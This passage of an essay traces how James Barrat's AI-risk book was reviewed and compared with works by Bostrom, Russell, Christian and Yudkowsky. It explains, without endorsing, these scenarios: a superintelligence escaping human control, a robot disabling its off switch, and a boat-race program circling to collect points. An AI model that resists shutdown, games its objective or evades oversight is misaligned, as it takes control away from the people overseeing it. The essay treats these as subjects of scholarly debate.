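Reviewers disagreed about how certain Barrat was. Bailey wrote that Barrat considered something like Skynet "practically inevitable". The *New York Journal of Books* reviewer found the book balanced and thought it did not forecast an inevitable catastrophe. Neither reading is quite right. Barrat usually wrote that disaster was likely, or that it would follow unless people took great care, but he said so often and forcefully enough that a reader could easily miss the qualification.

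Gareth John, whose 2016 review was the most hostile, complained mainly about that forcefulness. He called the book a "rhetorical tract" and listed about a dozen of Barrat's gloomiest sentences as evidence of confirmation bias. He also pointed out that Barrat attributes human feelings to machines after warning readers not to. In the book, Yudkowsky corrects Barrat for assuming that a superintelligence could get bored with a goal.

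The list shows that Barrat had made up his mind, but a writer can investigate a question before arguing for a firm conclusion. Barrat also printed Yudkowsky's correction, which a pure propagandist would have left out. John, the book's harshest reviewer, agreed that AI carried enormous risks and that people should discuss them now, so he objected mainly to how Barrat made the case.

A more damaging review came in February 2014 from the Bayesian Investor blogger, who already knew Yudkowsky's work. He wrote that Barrat presented Yudkowsky's ideas in a slightly more organized but less rigorous way, and showed too little curiosity about why experts disagreed. He thought the weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI considered this too improbable to spend time on, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider.

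The blogger asked what would follow if the change took years, or if a reader put the chance of the first AGI conquering the world at 1 percent. He also questioned the assumption that a machine would take its instructions literally, since software clever enough to take over the world might be clever enough to understand what its makers had meant. Yudkowsky usually answers that a machine could understand what people meant without caring about it, but the blogger was right that Barrat had hardly engaged with the dispute. The blogger concluded that the book would do little to change the minds of people who already had opinions. If so, it could have much more influence on newcomers than on AI researchers.

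### Musk's recommendation

On August 3, 2014, Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted that Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to The CEO Library, a website that collects book recommendations, he then called Barrat's *Our Final Invention* "also worth reading" in a second tweet on AI risk.

Journalists treated Barrat's book as the second recommendation too. *The Christian Science Monitor*'s *Elon Musk* reported that users had retweeted and favorited the tweet about Bostrom thousands of times, and mentioned Barrat further down. In October, after Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", the newspaper mentioned both books again in *Will the machines take over?*

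Ten months after the book's publication, Adam Pasick brought more of Barrat's argument to readers of *Defense One*, a publication about defense and national security. In *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014), he summarized the argument about drives and quoted Barrat's warning that a self-improving system would "go to lengths we'd deem ridiculous" to fulfill its goals. Marcus had quoted the same sentence and credited the idea to Omohundro, as Barrat had taken care to do, but Pasick presented it as Barrat's own.

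It is unclear how much Barrat influenced Musk. The personal finance magazine Money said in *5 Books About the Future That Tech Billionaire Elon Musk Swears By* that the book "no doubt" made Musk aware of AI's dangers, but gave no evidence. Musk had already talked about AI and *The Terminator* on the business channel CNBC in June 2014. He could have read Barrat before then, or picked up the worry elsewhere and liked the book because it agreed with him.

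In a listing on NetGalley, a site that offers advance copies to reviewers, a publisher claims that Musk named *Our Final Invention* one of five books everyone should read about the future. No known statement by Musk contains such a list. The most likely source is the article in Money, whose staff compiled a list of five books that Musk had recommended on separate occasions. Business Insider compiled *11 books Elon Musk thinks everyone should read* the same way and traced Musk's recommendation of Barrat's book to a 2014 tweet.

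The dates cast some doubt on this explanation. Money's list included Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which came out in 2017, but NetGalley archived its listing in April 2016. The publisher may have updated the description later or relied on an earlier list. Either way, the evidence supports only the claim that Musk called the book worth reading, not that he told everyone to read it.

Barrat soon appeared alongside more famous people. After Hawking warned that AI could end the human race, Time published *5 Very Smart People Who Think Artificial Intelligence Could Bring the Apocalypse*. Barrat was one of the five, according to his author page at Penguin Random House Canada. A year earlier, reviewers had to explain who he was and why anyone should take the subject seriously.

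### Urban's essays

Tim Urban introduced the subject to readers of his blog, *Wait But Why*, in two long illustrated essays. He published the second, *The AI Revolution*, on January 27, 2015. Urban distinguished between a machine that thinks faster than people and one that thinks better. He argued that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not build a skyscraper, because it would lack the mental abilities needed to plan one. He imagined intelligence as a staircase, on which a machine two steps above people would exceed them by as much as they exceed chimpanzees. A self-improving machine might take years to climb one step from the chimpanzees' level but only hours per step once it was above people. It might end up so far above them that they could not understand its abilities even if it tried to explain them.

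This is Good's intelligence explosion, and the timing resembles that of Barrat's Busy Child. But Urban gave more space to the hopeful outcome and presented immortality and extinction as the two main possibilities.

At the end of the essay, Urban recommended three books. A repost of his source list, *Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI)*, preserves the wording. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the most rigorous and thorough look at the dangers, Barrat's book "the best overall overview of the whole topic and fun to read", and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* controversial and a lot of fun. This is one of the better endorsements Barrat's book received, because Urban had no declared tie to Barrat and had read widely enough to compare the book with its main rivals. But he listed more than two dozen other works, including Vinge's and Joy's essays, so the list doesn't show how much of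 his own account came from Barrat.

Rob Reid, the author of the novel *After On*, interviewed Barrat for a podcast in 2017. In his introduction for Boing Boing (2017), Reid called *Our Final Invention* the "gateway drug" that had led him to think about the risk from superintelligence.

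## Its standing beside Bostrom, Russell and Christian, 2014 to 2026

When Urban recommended Barrat's book in 2015, the main competing warning was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, followed with *Human Compatible* in 2019, and the science writer Brian Christian with *The Alignment Problem* in 2020. Christian's title is the usual name for the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people intend.

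| Book | Author's standing | What was new | Remedy | Prominent admirers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Final Invention* (2013) | Documentary filmmaker | Reporting on other people's arguments; Good's 1998 note | Talks among developers; a partnership of companies and governments | Elon Musk, Tim Urban |
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | Oxford philosopher and institute director | A systematic analysis with its own vocabulary | Research on controlling machines and giving them good goals | Musk, Bill Gates, Sam Altman |
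| *Human Compatible* (2019) | Co-author of a standard AI textbook | A case against building machines with fixed goals | Machines that are unsure what people want and defer to them | Reviewers at *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* |
| *The Alignment Problem* (2020) | Science writer | Evidence from systems that already existed | Technical research by the people he interviewed | Ezra Klein, Satya Nadella |

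### What the later books added

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom named two ideas that Barrat had explained informally. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine as clever as Einstein might aim only to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. It is a more careful version of Omohundro's basic AI drives.

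Bostrom analyzed the speed of an intelligence explosion in much more depth than Barrat. Good's definition had left open how large each improvement would be. In Bostrom's model, a machine's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose the machine does all the work, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, as in Barrat's Busy Child story. If the difficulty rises in proportion to its intelligence, the machine gains the same amount every year and there is no explosion.

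The formula cannot show which case is closer to the truth, but it gave critics something definite to dispute. Brundage's 2015 review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, collected several of their objections. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so one project could hardly improve them all much faster than the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that the difficulty might grow exponentially, and noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Barrat's figure of 3 percent per rewrite did much less to help readers ask such questions.

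Bostrom also gave far more space to remedies. He sorted them into ways of limiting what a machine can do, such as confining it or shutting it down at the first sign of danger, and ways of shaping what it tries to do, such as having it learn human values. Brundage thought that none of the better ideas was detailed enough to use soon, and that the advice to governments and companies was abstract. Like Barrat, Bostrom had no solution, but his book gave researchers a list of problems to work on.

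Russell proposed a different design, in which a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to let people switch it off, which Omohundro's chess robot lacked.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 100 points and a 40 percent chance of losing the owner 100. If it disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected gain is 20 points. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops it whenever the plan is bad, the expected gain is 60, so the robot does better by its own standard when the owner stays in charge.

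The result depends on the owner recognizing a bad plan, and the advantage disappears once the robot is certain that its plan is good. Even so, it is a real answer to Omohundro, and Barrat had nothing comparable in 2013.

Russell moved the argument into more prestigious publications, but his credentials did not end the older dispute about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous at all. David Leslie, an ethicist who reviewed Russell's book for *Nature*, saw no intelligence in its imaginary robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *The New York Times* that general intelligence could not exist without common sense and values. A MetaFilter commenter had raised much the same objection to Barrat's argument in 2013.

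Christian's method was the closest to Barrat's, since he too built a book out of interviews with researchers. But Barrat had to imagine an AI that imprisons people to keep them safe, while Christian could describe a real program that was supposed to win a boat race and instead drove in circles collecting points. Christian also wrote about the scores that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit more crimes. His better examples were partly luck, since he had seven more years of AI research to draw on. They also made his book less alarming, because a reader could accept everything he wrote about the boat without believing that machines would ever threaten humanity.

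Barrat's one remaining advantage over Bostrom and Russell was that he was easier to read. Bostrom admitted in his preface that he had tried to write an easy book and had probably not succeeded, and *The Daily Telegraph* called it "a hard read". In *The Times*, James McConnachie wrote that *Human Compatible* was "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs" and that its technical parts were too difficult. He evidently thought in 2019 that no one had yet written that book, although Barrat had tried to six years earlier.

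### Barrat and Bostrom in one review

Berke's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reviewed Barrat and Bostrom together with Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012). The essay appeared in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a US Air Force journal, so it introduced Barrat's book to military readers. Berke treated Kurzweil and Barrat as opponents who drew on the same evidence, such as Apple's Siri and IBM's *Jeopardy!*-winning Watson. She thought each corrected the other, because Kurzweil explained how AI was approaching and Barrat explained the hazards.

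Berke wrote that Bostrom, by contrast, supplied the context and vocabulary that let both sides "address the same questions", although his book demanded more thought from its readers. This seems right, and it helps explain why Bostrom's terms lasted, since people who disagreed with him could still use them.

In Berke's summary, Barrat argues that any nonzero chance of human-level AI obliges people to take the risk seriously, because humanity's existence is at stake. In that form the argument is too broad, since it would apply to every far-fetched story about extinction. Baum made a stronger argument by comparing AI with asteroids, a risk that governments already spend money on, and claiming that the AI risk was larger.

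Berke also described Barrat's AI as a "killing machine" that would either seek domination or unwittingly destroy the planet's resources. Barrat had stressed the second possibility, but he also described a machine that wants its freedom, which made it easy to read him as warning of the first.

She complained mainly that all three authors neglected earlier technologies whose predicted disasters had not happened, such as nuclear weapons, where deliberate cooperation and technical safeguards had helped. Barrat could fairly have replied that this was his own view, since he had asked for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he had proposed that in an interview, which a reviewer of the book could easily have missed.

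### Who received the credit

Bostrom's book quickly attracted more powerful supporters. It reached number 17 on *The New York Times* science bestseller list for August 2014. In March 2015, Gates said he would "highly recommend" it, and Altman, who co-founded OpenAI that year, called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. Brundage noted that Musk had given $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, of which $1.5 million would go to a center that Bostrom led. Barrat had no institute that donors could fund in response to his warning.

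Calum Chace, who wrote *Surviving AI*, told Roell in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was so thorough, and his credentials so solid, that Gates, Hawking and Musk took notice and began to speak publicly. Of the three, only Gates fits the dates. Hawking had published a warning with Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark in May 2014, and Musk had talked about AI on CNBC in June, both before the book came out in July.

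Musk may still have taken the idea from Bostrom, who thanks him in the book's acknowledgments for "extensive discussions" while it was in progress. Those discussions make it somewhat less likely that Musk was alerted by Barrat, which is what Money magazine supposed, although he could have been reading Barrat at the same time.

In the same acknowledgments, Bostrom thanks nearly sixty people for discussions, including Yudkowsky, Russell and Legg, but not Barrat. He does not thank Omohundro either, though he plainly built on Omohundro's work, so a missing name is poor evidence about influence. The dates are better evidence. Oxford University Press had acquired Bostrom's book by November 2013, a month after Barrat's came out, and Bostrom had been working on the subject for years, so he is unlikely to have needed Barrat for his main argument. Where he mentions the people who popularized the idea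 of a technological singularity, he names Vinge and Kurzweil.

Scholars paid Barrat a little attention. Brundage listed *Our Final Invention* among the earlier works on long-term AI risk, as an example of "journalistic books", and judged *Superintelligence* clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than all of them. The label is accurate, but it placed Barrat among writers whom scholars mention once before turning to their main subject.

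Later writers sometimes gave Bostrom credit that belonged to others. In a *New Scientist* review of four new AI books, Wilkins (2024) wrote that Bostrom had "conjured the idea" of an AI so much smarter than people that it could threaten their existence. Good had described such a machine in 1965, Vinge had warned in 1993 that it might lead to human extinction, and Barrat had written a book about the danger the year before Bostrom's. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a review of *Human Compatible*, listed earlier books by experts, naming Bostrom, Tegmark and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan. It did not include Barrat, who is not an expert.

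Reading lists are a rougher measure. An undated one from How We Get To Next, a magazine that ran from 2014 to 2019, recommends only three books, by Kurzweil, Barrat and Bostrom. Urban had recommended the same three, and the list includes his essays as the starting point for beginners, so it probably reflects his recommendations rather than a separate judgment. Chace's five choices in 2015 included Kurzweil and Bostrom but not Barrat.

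Barrat is also missing from two later lists, though neither omission is strong evidence of his standing. The Economist's *The five best books to understand AI*, from August 2022, left out all four of the books compared here, but included *Possible Minds*, a collection with an essay by Russell. Penguin, a publisher with its own books to sell, recommended Russell and Tegmark in a list compiled after ChatGPT appeared, but left out Bostrom and Christian as well as Barrat.

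Bostrom's book still has admirers, even among people who think little of current AI. In *Book Review*, Eden (2026) called today's language models "crap" but wanted to travel back in time and give everyone a copy of *Superintelligence*.

### Barrat's second warning

Barrat worked on subjects besides AI in the decade after 2013 rather than campaigning full-time. According to Macmillan Speakers, he made a public television film about Zika and Ebola in 2016 and another about suicide in 2022, with a companion book in 2024. Bostrom and Russell, meanwhile, led research centers and trained or hired people to carry on their work.

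ChatGPT gave publishers a reason to return to Barrat. Quercus reissued *Our Final Invention* in Britain ten years after its first publication, with what it called an "urgent new preface". The publisher advertises the book as having predicted much of the "intelligence explosion" that was "now ripping through our culture". This badly stretches Good's term, which does not describe a sudden boom in chatbots. Barrat deserves more credit for worrying that engineers would not understand what happened inside neural networks, which turned out to be a fair description of the systems behind the boom.

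He put that worry near the start of his next book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*. Macmillan Speakers gave its publication date as September 2, 2025, while Kirkus Reviews gives September 16. Its listed chapters include one on generative AI "on trial", three on the intelligence explosion and one called "The alignment problem" (Barrat, 2025).

Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion* sets out the argument in five steps. Generative AI, which produces text and pictures, makes things up and gains abilities that nobody programmed. Companies and governments are nevertheless racing to build AGI. An AGI could set off Good's intelligence explosion, and the resulting superintelligence could do terrible harm if its goals differed even slightly from what is good for people. Barrat ends with the ways this might happen, from badly worded instructions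 to automated weapons, and calls for strong oversight, regulation and openness.

Barrat now draws on the writers who overtook him. He quotes Russell on how little anyone understands generative AI, and retells Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Both men have clearly influenced Barrat, but it is hard to show that he influenced either of them.

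Barrat's case still has an old weakness. He imagines an AI that is asked to eliminate cancer and does so by eliminating people, and he adds that AI has never demonstrated common sense. That claim was hard to defend in 2025, when chatbots handled many everyday questions well. His argument does not need it anyway, because, as Yudkowsky usually replies, a machine could understand what people meant without caring about it.

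Trade reviewers disagreed about *The Intelligence Explosion*. Kirkus Reviews called it gripping and thought its plentiful notes would help readers who wanted to go further. Publishers Weekly complained that Barrat included few alternative perspectives, and concluded that the book "frightens more than it convinces". The Bayesian Investor blogger had similarly complained in 2014 that Barrat was too incurious about why experts disagreed. Barrat had also become gloomier, and writes that he doesn't "think we're going to make it".

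His endorsers had become more varied. In 2013 several of the main ones had led MIRI or helped to found the Cambridge center. The bookseller The Nile's page for *The Intelligence Explosion* reproduces praise from Tallinn again, but also from Tegmark, Omohundro and Marcus. In 2013 Marcus had accused Barrat of a "glib presumption" about what machines would do. In 2025 he still thought AGI might be decades away, but he wrote that Barrat was right about people being unprepared for it. Omohundro was more hopeful than Barrat and said he believed the problems had solutions.

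### Yudkowsky addresses the public

Barrat spent much of 2013 explaining Yudkowsky's ideas to people who did not read MIRI's papers. In September 2025, the month Barrat's new book came out, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society described their book as a "mass-market version" of the case they had long made to AI insiders.

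Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies now make AI, which, as Startup Daily's *Two new books argue AI is an existential threat to human control* explains, they describe as growing systems rather than crafting them. Training rewards a system for behaving well, but nobody understands how the trillion or so numbers inside it produce the behavior, so nobody can be sure what it will pursue once it is more capable. They compare the outcome to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, in which a human player can easily predict that Stockfish will win but not which moves it will win with.

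The comparison shows why people would probably lose a contest with a superintelligence, but not why there would be one. That claim depends on the earlier point about unpredictable goals, which is much easier to dispute.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to track AI chips as they track uranium and to limit how many anyone can own. In 2010 Yudkowsky and his colleagues thought a restrictive global treaty would be too hard to enforce. Barrat's call for oversight seems mild compared with the new position.

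According to the publisher's description on Apple Books, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was an instant *New York Times* bestseller, and *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* were among the publications that named it one of the year's best books. The description also quotes Urban, who had once recommended Barrat's book as the best overview of the subject, as writing that the new book might "prove to be the most important book of our time".

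Many critics disliked it. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* reported that Stephen Marche, in *The New York Times*, had compared reading it to spending time with annoying students. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) was just as hostile, but acknowledged that Yudkowsky had helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman had credited him with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had thus reached some of the most important people in AI without a popularizer.

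Journalists did not always pair Yudkowsky and Soares's new book with Barrat's. The *San Francisco Chronicle* covered the two together, under a headline that quoted Yudkowsky and Soares, but the essay in Startup Daily paired their book with *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's history of OpenAI.

By then politicians had taken up the subject. According to the same essay, Vice President JD Vance had mentioned AI 2027, a scenario in which self-improving AI escapes human control, and California's governor had signed a law requiring developers of the most advanced AI to report safety incidents. In 2026 the public television station WXXI introduced Barrat as the journalist who had foreseen the threat.
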